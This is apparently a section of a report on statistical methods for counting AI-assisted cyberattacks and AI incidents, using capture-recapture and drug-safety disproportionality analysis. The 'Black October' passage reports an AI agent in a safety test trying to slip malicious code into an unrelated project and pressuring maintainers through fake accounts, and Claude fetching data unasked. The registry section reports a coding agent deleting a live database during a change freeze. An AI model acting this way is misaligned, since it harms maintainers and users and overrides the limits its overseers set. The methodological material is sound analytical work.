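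### Estimating the total from two lists

When incident reports come from more than one source, the overlap between the sources can help estimate how many incidents all of them missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 40 per cent of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40 per cent of the population.

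Suppose a security firm has a list of 60 AI-assisted attacks and an AI company has a list of 50 from the same year, with 20 attacks on both. The firm's list contains 20 of the company's 50, or 40 per cent. If it contains the same share of all attacks, the total is 60 / 0.4, or 150. Chapman's formula adjusts this slightly, because the simple version tends to run high when the lists share few cases:

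total = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 147.

The two lists together contain 90 different attacks, so about 57 are missing from both. The usual 95 per cent interval for the total is roughly 109 to 186.

In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (2022), Rey, Gras and colleagues applied the simple version to drug-induced kidney injuries at a French hospital. A search of the hospital's records found 445 cases, and the national pharmacovigilance database held 36; 27 cases were in both. The estimated total was 593 cases, so the database had received only 6.1 per cent of the total, even though French law requires health professionals to report such cases.

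Uncertainty grows quickly as the number of shared cases falls. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, matched 16 reports of miscarriage after a flu vaccination in Taiwan with 135 cases in a database of medical records. Only six cases were in both, and the estimated total of 329 miscarriages had an interval from 196 to 553. (The estimated rate of miscarriage was below the usual rate.)

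Both teams could use identity data or patient records to recognise the same case in two lists. Someone comparing lists of cyberattacks may have only a rough date, an industry and the name one security company gave the attackers. If an analyst recognised only 10 of the 20 shared attacks in the invented example, the estimate would almost double, to 282. Anthropic's 832 anonymised accounts could not be used as one of the lists.

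### Lists that copy each other

The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Suppose the AI company had copied 20 attacks from the security firm's reports in place of 20 it had found itself. The lists would still have 60 and 50 entries, but 40 would now be shared, and the estimate would fall to 75. The actual number of attacks hasn't changed, and the lists together now cover 70 of them instead of 90. Yet the estimate implies that only about five are missing, because the copied entries make each list look more complete than it is. If the company had copied all 50 of the firm's entries, the estimate would be 60, which implies that none are missing.

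Comparing public AI incident databases is a poor way to estimate how many incidents go unreported, because the databases rely heavily on the same news coverage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit an incident after reading an article about it, and the OECD's monitor processes news articles, so both are likely to include a break-in that made headlines and miss one that didn't. The MIT tracker would be an even worse second list because, according to *The Agent Incident Registry*, it only relabels incidents from the AI Incident Database.

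Two lists can overlap too much even when neither copies from the other, because some cases are easier for both to find. In the French study, 53 per cent of the cases in the national database were of the most severe grade, compared with 18 per cent of those that only the hospital search found. If severe cases were also easier to find in hospital records, the overlap was too large and the estimate of 593 was too low. Careless attackers could have the same effect, since an AI company is more likely to ban them and a security firm is more likely to find their servers.

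Rey and colleagues could not test statistically whether their sources were independent, because they had only two. With three or more sources, researchers can model which ones tend to share cases, but the choice of model can change the estimate. The British government used six sources to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. Silverman, the statistician who produced that figure, later found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that some ways of choosing a model could lead to one of them.

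### Attacks that no list could contain

Adding more lists doesn't help count incidents that have no chance of appearing on any of them. Suppose that, besides the 147 attacks in the example, skilled groups carried out another 300 with open-weight models on their own machines and left no evidence. The lists would still have 60 and 50 entries with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 147, with the same interval, but the true total would be 447.

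The same limit applies to deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses overlapping records to estimate how many fatal incidents went unrecorded. Its data cannot include incidents that every reporting system missed, so the estimate has to assume that those incidents resemble the recorded ones closely enough for the overlap to indicate how many there are. For cyberattacks, this assumption is least plausible for the attacks that matter most, because the attackers who are best at hiding may also be the most capable. An estimate of 147 should therefore carry a label such as "attacks of a kind that these two sources could have found", and anyone who needs a figure for all attacks should treat it as closer to a minimum.

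Researchers can check whether the method works on cases whose true number they know. Binette and Steorts (2021) did this in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, by constructing subsets of modern slavery data with known totals. Investigators could run a similar test for cyberattacks with a seized control panel like Hive's. They could take the victims named in it as the known total, look for them in two separate sources, such as police reports and insurance claims, and compare the resulting estimate with that total. A close match would support using the method for ransomware, but it would not show how many attackers had used AI.

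## Separating a rise in attacks from a rise in reporting

The share of attacks that people report can change from year to year, so a rising count may mean more attacks, more reporting or both. *AI Hacking Incidents*, Miessler's ledger of published cases, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 201 cases (177 × 365/321), or 2.5 times the 2025 total. Miessler warns that the counts show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened".

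### Three factors behind one count

The three factors behind a count of reports also multiply when each is expressed as growth from one year to the next:

growth in reports = growth in exposure × growth in incidents per unit of exposure × growth in the probability of a report.

For the ledger, exposure could be the amount of malicious use, such as the hours that attackers spend working with AI models. Suppose that malicious use doubled between 2025 and 2026 and that the chance of a report rose by half. Both figures are assumptions. Incidents per unit of use then changed by a factor of

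2.516 / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 0.84,

which is a fall of 16 per cent. The number of attacks would still have risen by 68 per cent (2.516 / 1.5 ≈ 1.68). Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Malicious use multiplied by | Chance of a report multiplied by | Change in attacks | Change in attacks per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | +68% | −16% |
| 2 | 1 | +152% | +26% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | +110% | +40% |
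| 1.2 | 3 | −16% | −30% |

Attacks per unit of use fell if the product of the first two columns is more than about 2.5, and rose if it is less. The change in the number of attacks depends only on the reporting column, so that column is all someone needs to decide how many investigators to hire. Judging whether each hour of misuse has become more dangerous also requires knowing how much misuse there was.

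The case in the last row is possible because a low reporting rate can multiply several times over. If 5 per cent of attacks led to a public report in 2025 and 15 per cent did in 2026, the number of reports would triple even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

### How much attention changes drug reporting

Drug-safety researchers have studied whether reporting follows a predictable pattern after a drug's launch. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how British reports of adverse reactions to a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for about two years and then fell, a pattern researchers now call the Weber effect. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were to pay special attention to new drugs for their first two years. People who cite the effect often omit Weber's observation that the later fall came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers,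 stayed fairly constant.

In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 334,984 American reports about 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports generally rose for about nine months and then stayed level. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data showed a significant decline after the second year. The researchers had no figures for how many people took each drug, so level counts could hide a fall in reports per patient if use was still growing, but they cite an FDA study that adjusted for use and found no Weber effect. However, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect in European reports for one of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

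A peak in reports after launch can also reflect a real peak in incidents. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used Japanese data on every patient who took the drug iguratimod, so it did not depend on doctors deciding which cases to report. Adverse reactions were most common just after launch and fell once the manufacturer introduced safety measures. Similarly, misuse reports could fall some months after an AI model's release because the developer had improved its safeguards rather than because investigators had lost interest.

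Warnings can also prompt extra reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reporting after real FDA alerts with reporting after "sham" alerts, dated five quarters before the real ones. This comparison was possible for 43 drugs. Over the next two quarters, reports rose by at least 1 per cent after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least 50 per cent after seven of each.

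This comparison may understate the effect of alerts. In the researchers' longer analysis, the four quarters after the sham alert are the same four quarters before the real one. If the FDA issued an alert because reports had been building up, that build-up would count as a rise after the sham alert and make any rise after the real alert look smaller. The results for the specific reactions named in the alerts fit this explanation. Over four quarters, the median change was a rise of 59 per cent after the sham alerts and a fall of 5 per cent after the real ones. AdverseEvents, a company that mined the FDA's database, paid for the study and employed most of its authors, so it had an interest in showing that the data were reliable.

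Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts have a large effect on reporting. Earlier researchers found that three of four warnings in Italy led to more reports. In the United States, reports of severe muscle damage with statins rose sharply after a warning about one of them, cerivastatin. Analysts can't use a standard correction for publicity, because most alerts seem to have little effect on reporting while a few have a large one.

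Analysts can also blame publicity too quickly for a rise in reports. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) discusses dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA had approved in October 2010. The agency received unusually many reports of serious and fatal bleeding, at a higher rate than for warfarin, the older treatment, although the main trial had found no significant difference between the two. Husten (2013), in *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran*, reports that the three FDA officials who wrote the paper checked insurance records, found no greater risk with dabigatran and called the reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting".

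The insurance records showed 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days at risk with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin, according to NHS's *A Comparison of Results*, but trials taken together put the risk 41 per cent higher with dabigatran. In May 2014 the FDA (2014) reported that a study of Medicare patients also found more gastrointestinal bleeding with dabigatran, though fewer strokes and deaths. The agency suggested that the patients' ages might explain why its two studies disagreed, according to The Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Increases GI Bleeding But Not Heart Attack Risk, Medicare Data Show* (2014). Publicity may well have increased the number of reports, but at least one of the risks they described was probably real.

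### What could increase reports about AI

A model launch can increase both exposure and reporting, because attackers try the new model while its developer, journalists and security researchers watch it more closely. A famous case can increase reporting for longer. After Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in November 2025, security firms had more reason to look for traces of AI in break-ins that they might previously have recorded as ordinary.

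New detection teams can also increase reporting. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists active monitoring projects, along with media attention and official warnings, among the causes of stimulated reporting. A team that starts examining old account records can publish several years of misuse in one month. The ledger dates five operations by different groups using ChatGPT to February 2024, and these make up nearly a fifth of that year's cases. February is more likely to be when the five operations were disclosed than when all five groups attacked.

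New legal duties can change the number and kind of reports. In Germany, reports of adverse reactions to drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) rose between 2017 and 2018, probably because companies had to start forwarding non-serious cases to the European database. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that the increase was mostly in reports from consumers and reports of non-serious reactions. Reports fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines instead. A major cybersecurity emergency could similarly leave investigators with less time to work out whether other attackers had used AI.

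The new AI laws may affect public counts less than the German change affected drug reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and neither requires the reports to be made public. A government's own count could therefore rise sharply while public counts barely changed.

### Black October

In October 2026, so many AI-related security incidents became public that cybersecurity experts called the month "Black October". *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) describes a mixture of attacks, newly discovered flaws, human errors and unauthorised actions by AI agents.

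A careful case series would not count some of these events as October attacks. During a test by the AI Security Institute in July, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainers. That incident belongs under July, among events without a malicious user. In another case, Claude obtained vote totals from a public data hub in Georgia without being asked. Anthropic first said the model had got around a paywall but later confirmed that it had not. The episode might have attracted little notice in a quieter month.

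Other events were clearly malicious. A hacker used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing defences, in a campaign from late September to early October. Attackers were also exploiting the two PHP flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. The American cybersecurity agency CISA initially saw no exploitation, but five days later it added the flaws to its list of those under active attack. Disclosure gave attackers useful information and defenders a reason to look for attacks, so both attacks and detection probably increased that week.

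Lake's examples don't show how much of the wave came from publicity, but the dates of the events could help. If publicity was drawing out older cases, the average time between an event and its disclosure should have grown in October. If attacks increased instead, more of the disclosures should concern events from the previous few weeks. To check this, an analyst would need the dates for the whole wave and for an ordinary month.

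### A method that allows for no answer

Mengesha and colleagues, in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, set out a way to separate changes in harm from changes in exposure. The analyst begins with a monitoring question in four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe (SORT). The question has the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence:

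| Tier | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources |
| 3 | A range suggested by experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or they cannot agree |

The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines how much confidence to place in the result. News-based incident databases normally provide only a minimum for the harm. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per unit of exposure, and the direction of the trends determines one of four trajectories:

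| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues can classify a trend as "mitigating" even when harm hasn't fallen. Reported crashes involving self-driving vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled. The trend is classified as mitigating because crashes per mile fell by about 42 per cent.

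If either trend is too uncertain, the answer is "unclassifiable". To decide this, the analyst states how far off each of the four estimates could be. A program then draws many random values within those margins and calculates how often each trajectory results, giving more weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of either trend is in doubt. In the first row of the earlier table, malicious use doubled and attacks rose by 68 per cent. If each estimate is probably right to within a factor of two, the formula gives "unclassifiable" a weight of 84 per cent. Real estimates of malicious use would probably be less accurate than that.

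Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer a data breach each year when attackers target them using AI. The AI Incident Database had one matching incident in the year to October 2024 and two in the year to October 2025, while the OECD monitor had three and four.

Verizon's annual breach reports, which draw on investigators, insurers and police, covered far more cases but showed no consistent trend. Confirmed breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50. The victim's size was unknown in about 70 per cent of cases, and the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, so the fall may not be real.

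Verizon also doesn't record which breaches involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI. This lets them use Verizon's figures, but it turns a question about AI into one about breaches in general. They also had no measure of exposure, which would require a count of failed and undetected attacks. Their verdict was "unclassifiable", which is right on this evidence. They suggest that government authorities may be able to answer the question, because financial companies report breaches directly to those authorities.

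A question closer to what a cyber range tests would be how many small companies lose control of their whole network per quarter, among those whose networks an intruder enters with an AI agent. AI companies could estimate part of this exposure from their telemetry, but not the part involving open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines.

### Checking a rise in reports

Analysts should count each incident in the month it happened, not the month a report on it was published. Otherwise, if a company publishes reports twice a year, attacks will appear to surge twice a year. When investigators know only a range of dates, analysts can calculate the trend using the earliest and then the latest possible months to see whether it changes.

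Counts by event date are too low for recent months, because some incidents haven't come to light yet. Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves out the latest three months for this reason. Analysts who can't wait can estimate the missing cases from past delays. Suppose that, of the cases investigators eventually disclose, they have usually disclosed 40 per cent within a month of the event. If they have disclosed 12 cases from last month, the eventual total should be about 12 / 0.4, or 30. But if a new law or detection team has raised that early share to 60 per cent, the total should be about 20, and the estimate of 30 would show a rise that did not happen. Analysts should therefore recalculate the delay whenever reporting practices change.

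A comparison series can help distinguish the effect of publicity from a real change in attacks. Publicity should affect the incidents in this series in much the same way as the incidents being studied, but the suspected change should not affect them. The ledger allows an imperfect comparison because it separates attacks in which AI only assisted a person from those in which AI did some of the attack work itself.

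| | 2025 | 2026, at an annual rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did attack work | 13 | 90 | 6.9 times |
| AI assisted a person | 67 | 111 | 1.7 times |

If the chance of being reported changed equally for both groups, attacks in which AI did some of the work grew about four times as much as the others. For reporting alone to explain the gap, the chance of being reported would have had to grow about four times as much for those attacks. It probably did grow somewhat more, because an AI that hacks by itself is more newsworthy and investigators may have become more willing to describe an attack that way. The small 2025 figure is another reason for caution. Still, a fourfold gap is a lot to attribute to publicity, and it is better evidence of a real change than the rise in the ledger's total.

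The timeline should also mark new laws, model launches, famous cases, new detection teams and changes in how a database collects its entries. If reports jump just after one of these events and most of the extra cases are failed attempts or minor misuse, better reporting is the more likely explanation, as it was for the German ADHD drugs. A rise in confirmed data thefts with no such event around the same time would be much harder to attribute to reporting.

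## Disproportionality analysis of incident reports

Outsiders don't know how much attackers use each AI model, so they can't turn a count of attacks into a rate. Raw counts of adverse drug reaction reports mislead for the same reason. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a study that relied on such counts, gives an example from human medicine. In 2024 there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to the painkiller paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, but this may only be because many more people take paracetamol.

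Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by comparing the kinds of harm people report for each product, rather than the number of reports. For AI, this means checking whether a technique makes up a larger share of reports about one model than of reports about others.

### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, a database holds 700 reports of AI-assisted attacks, each naming one model. An analyst suspects that attackers use Model M unusually often with technique T, such as copying passwords from a computer's memory. The analyst counts each report once, even if it mentions several techniques.

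| | Names T | Doesn't name T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | *a* = 12 | *b* = 88 | 100 |
| All other models | *c* = 30 | *d* = 570 | 600 |
| Total | 42 | 658 | 700 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides T's share of the reports about M by its share of the reports about other models:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

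ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (12 / 88) / (30 / 570) ≈ 2.59.

The two are close when T is rare. The ROR makes it easier to see why the analyst doesn't need to know how much people use each model. The count *a* is the product of M's use by attackers, the number of T attacks per unit of use, and the chance that someone reports such an attack. The count *b* is a similar product for all other attacks with M. Both include M's use, so it cancels in *a* / *b*. The use of the other models likewise cancels in *c* / *d*.

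Under-reporting can also cancel out of the ROR. If people report T attacks half as often as other attacks for every model, the ROR stays the same. It changes if they become more likely to report T attacks with M in particular.

The information component (IC) starts from an expected count. T appears in 42 of the 700 reports, or 6 per cent, so if M were typical, T would appear in 6 of its 100 reports:

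expected = (*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*) / total = 100 × 42 / 700 = 6.

The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to the expected count, so it rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. Here it is log₂(12 / 6), or 1. The ratio is 2 rather than 2.4 because the expected count is calculated from the whole database, including M's own reports.

### Shrinkage and the screening rule

These measures are unstable when counts are small. One report where the analyst expected 0.1 is ten times the expected number, and so are 100 reports where the analyst expected 10. A single misread report could explain the one but not the hundred. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2013), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, propose a simple correction called shrinkage. In the IC, it adds one half to both counts:

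IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)].

The IC falls from 3.3 to 1.3 for the single report but stays at about 3.3 for the 100 reports. For Model M, it falls from 1 to 0.94.

In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) count a result as a statistical signal only if the lower end of the IC's 95 per cent interval is above zero. For Model M, the lower end is almost exactly zero, so the result is borderline.

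A related method, empirical Bayes, uses all the pairs of drugs and reactions in a database to estimate how much their ratios usually vary. It then adjusts each ratio towards the typical values, most strongly where counts are small. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes its use on the FDA's reports. The usual threshold is an EB05, the lower end of the adjusted ratio's 90 per cent interval, of at least 2. The table for Model M isn't enough to calculate EB05, because the adjustment depends on the rest of the database.

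The most common screening rule comes from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001). A pair passes if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts in the table are from those expected if model and technique were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. Model M passes with 12 reports, a PRR of 2.4 and a chi-squared value of about 7.4, or 6.3 with Yates's correction, a common adjustment for small counts.

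Evans and colleagues tried the rule on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain's Yellow Card database, and it produced 481 signals. On review, 70 per cent were known reactions and 13 per cent were probably due to the patients' underlying disease. The other 17 per cent, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. The rule was therefore a way to choose which reports experts should read first.

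Drug-safety staff need disproportionality analysis because nobody could read all the reports. The World Health Organization's database held almost 40 million, excluding suspected duplicates, when Fusaroli and colleagues analysed it. Miessler's ledger of AI hacking incidents had 289 cases, of which 119 named a model. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* treats even 500 reports as a small database. For now, an analyst can read every case in the ledger and would learn more from doing so than from a disproportionality ratio.

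A larger database would bring a different problem, because testing more pairs of models and techniques produces more false alarms. The accounts Anthropic banned used 482 techniques, so an analyst comparing ten models would have 4,820 pairs to test. Even if no technique were linked to any particular model, roughly 220 pairs could exceed the chi-squared threshold by chance, although the rule's other two conditions would remove many of them. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but Fusaroli and colleagues point out that it does not formally control their number. One remedy is to add a correction for multiple testing to the rule, as in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* (2026), a Japanese study of antibiotics.

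### Six reports from a press campaign

Suppose newspapers run a series about attackers using Model M for technique T. Security firms re-examine old break-ins and send in six reports that they would not otherwise have written. Without those six, the result looks quite different:

| | All reports | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| M's reports naming T | 12 of 100 | 6 of 94 |
| PRR | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| ROR | 2.59 | 1.30 |
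| Expected count | 6 | 4.9 |
| IC with shrinkage | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 7.4 | 0.3 |

The signal disappears. Removing just three of the reports would have been enough to bring the PRR below 2.

Notoriety bias is this kind of stimulated reporting, in which publicity about a drug and a reaction makes people more likely to report that pair. Fusaroli and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using reports that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism. The World Health Organization's database had one such report up to 1998. In 1999, after a fraudulent and now retracted paper had claimed a link, there were 42, compared with 0.4 expected. Shrinkage doesn't correct for this, because it protects against chance rather than publicity. With the formula above, the IC for those 42 reports is still about 5.6.

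Analysts can seldom identify the extra reports prompted by publicity, because few reports include the reason they were sent. It is easier to recalculate the disproportionality ratio each month and check whether it jumps after the publicity. For cyberattacks, a jump could reflect more attacks rather than just more reporting, because attackers may have learned the technique from the news.

### Why the ratio is not a risk

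The amount of use cancels out of a disproportionality measure, so the measure can't show how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers used Model M for one million hours, so that its rate is 12 reported T attacks per million hours. The PRR is 2.4 however long they used the other models, but the difference in rates depends on those hours. If they used the other models for 12 million hours, the rate for those models is 2.5, and M's is 4.8 times as high. If they used them for two million hours, the rate is 15, and M's is a fifth lower.

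A model that made every kind of attack ten times as common would have a PRR of 1 for every technique, because the shares would not change. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) liken the PRR to an older measure, the proportional mortality ratio, which compares the share of deaths from a given cause across groups. A group with few deaths from heart disease can have a high share of deaths from cancer even if cancer is no more common in it.

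A low ratio is also weak evidence of safety. A PRR of 0.5 for a technique T might mean that M's safeguards work, that attackers who use T with M are harder to catch, or that M has unusually many reports about other things. If M's developer started publishing every phishing case it found, adding 100 reports that don't involve T, M's PRR for T would fall from 2.4 to 1.2 even though the number of attacks using T hadn't changed.

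The ratio isn't evidence of cause, either. A report can name both M and T even if M didn't carry out T. For example, the attacker may have used the model to write a phishing email but copied the passwords with an ordinary hacking tool. EMA calls its statistical results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a better label than "risk" because it describes only what the analyst measured.

### Masking and the choice of comparator

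Publicity about one model can hide a signal about another, an effect that drug-safety researchers call masking. Suppose a famous campaign with Model N leads to 60 extra reports of T. T now accounts for 90 of the 660 reports about models other than M, or 13.6 per cent, and M's PRR drops to 0.88. M no longer stands out, even though the reports about it have not changed.

Heavy reporting of one drug can hide another drug's link to the same reaction and delay a warning for years. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. Fusaroli and colleagues found that reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins hid a possible link between the condition and venlafaxine, an antidepressant. With all reports included, the link did not stand out until 2010. When the researchers removed those reports, it was visible in 2003, with 14 reports compared with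 6 expected. An analyst of AI incidents could likewise repeat the calculation without the most heavily reported model or campaign.

Changing the comparison group can also create or remove a signal. Suppose the 600 reports about other models consist of 400 about chatbots and 200 about coding agents, which can run commands themselves:

| Comparison group | Reports naming T | Share | M's PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
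| All other models | 30 of 600 | 5% | 2.4 |
| Chatbots only | 8 of 400 | 2% | 6.0 |
| Coding agents only | 22 of 200 | 11% | 1.1 |

If M is a coding agent, then T appears to be common among coding agents, and M is ordinary in that group. The last row would be most useful to someone deciding whether to restrict M rather than its rivals. But a comparison limited to coding agents would miss a problem they all share. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart, which may look normal beside other cancer drugs because many of them do the same. It recommends starting with the whole database and using narrower groups, chosen in advance, as additional checks. Otherwise, an analyst could try several groups and publish whichever result looked most striking.

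### Confounding by attacker skill

Patients who take a drug often differ from those who don't. In the World Health Organization's database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin, compared with 114 expected. Doctors prescribe insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that listed diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 were of stroke with insulin, compared with 166 expected, so diabetes explained the apparent link.

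Attackers also choose their tools, and skill could have the same effect as diabetes. The totals for Model M might break down like this:

| Attackers | M's reports naming T | Other models' reports naming T | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 11 of 55 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Unskilled | 1 of 45 (2.2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 1.1 |
| All | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 2.4 |

Skilled attackers use T about ten times as often as unskilled ones, whichever model they have. Skilled attackers account for 55 per cent of the reports about M and 17 per cent of the others, and this difference produces nearly all of the PRR of 2.4.

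Separating the reports by skill works only if analysts can judge skill independently of the attack. If they call someone skilled because the attack used T, the analysis is circular. They might also mistake the model's abilities for the attacker's. If M lets unskilled people use T and analysts class those people as skilled because they succeeded, the adjustment would remove the uplift they were trying to measure. Analysts can judge skill better from what attackers did without the model's help.

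### What went wrong with drug studies

Disproportionality analysis has helped to find harms from drugs. In Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), the pharmacologist Charles Khouri gives the example of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug. An analysis of reports suggested a higher risk of bladder cancer, further studies supported it, and regulators changed the drug's label. Khouri estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of label changes after a drug goes on sale may come from drug safety databases.

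The method is also easy to misuse. Researchers published about 100 studies of the FDA's public database in 2021 and 600 in 2024. One journal, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, published 174 in 2024, nearly 60 per cent of its papers that year, and stopped accepting unsolicited ones in July 2025. Khouri criticizes many of these studies for having no research question. One paper linked the drug sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, a condition that doctors prescribe it to treat. Someone could make the same mistake with AI by reporting a strong association between network scanning and a model sold for security testing.

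Khouri and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* that papers presenting thousands of statistical associations as "safety signals" can cause groundless alarm and affect how doctors and patients behave. Public AI incident databases are as easy to download, and a company could use the same method to make a rival's model look dangerous.

In 2024, a group of 34 experts produced a checklist of 32 recommendations called READUS-PV, which Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*. Among other things, it asks researchers to:

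- explain why they are doing the analysis and why this kind of data suits it
- identify the comparison group and the threshold for a signal
- give the number of reports they excluded at each stage, with reasons
- publish every result with its confidence interval, including any additional checks
- make clear that the analysis alone cannot prove causation or measure incidence.

More than 75 per cent of earlier disproportionality analyses had left out essential details, and more than two thirds had overinterpreted or misinterpreted their findings. The reporting checklist covers how researchers describe a study, so a badly designed study can still comply with it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) calls the checklist's value in reducing false positives speculative, because nobody had yet demonstrated it on real studies. A checklist adapted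 for AI incidents should also require researchers to report the model version and the evidence that attackers used AI.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, contains a real example of a misleading comparison. Kumar and colleagues merged duplicates, which left 487 records of events involving AI agents. The records cover attacks, accidents, and flaws that researchers found before anyone was harmed. In one accident, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes.

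In one comparison, Kumar and colleagues used the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records about assistants, which work under a user's direction, and in 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. If the ratio between these rates were treated as a PRR, it would easily pass the rule from 2001, with a value of 6.4, 32 cases of harm and a chi-squared value of about 36.

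But the events became public in different ways:

| How the event became public | Assistants: records with harm | Fully autonomous: records with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

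Disclosed flaws and research demonstrations rarely involve harm. They make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about autonomous systems, so most of the gap in harm rates comes from what researchers chose to study and publish. In the other two categories combined, harm occurred in six of the seven records about assistants (86 per cent) and 30 of the 33 about autonomous systems (91 per cent).

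Kumar and colleagues also adjusted for this difference across the full catalogue of 487 records. They calculated that 42 per cent of records for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems would involve harm if each group had the same mix of categories as the whole catalogue. These figures are not directly comparable with the 8 and 54 per cent, which come from the smaller set. Applying the same mix to the smaller set gives about 35 and 43 per cent. That still removes most of the gap, but the figure for assistants depends heavily on three attacks in the wild.

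A few prolific sources also affect the registry's figures. Harm occurred in 24 per cent of all 336 records, but in 31 per cent of those left after excluding a single security research site, and in 40 per cent after excluding the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of these figures measures the risk of using an agent. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they classified them. The adjustment works against that interest because it makes autonomous agents look less unusual.

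### Inside one provider's records

Disproportionality analysis is more promising within a single AI company. The company knows which model version each account used and for how long, and it can search all its records with the same detection system. If Anthropic added the model version and hours of use to records like those of its 832 banned accounts, it could fill in a two-by-two table for each technique and screen for unusual pairs of model version and technique. It could then calculate attack rates per hour of use for those pairs, which would show whether a high proportional reporting ratio reflected more attacks using that technique or fewer attacks of other kinds.

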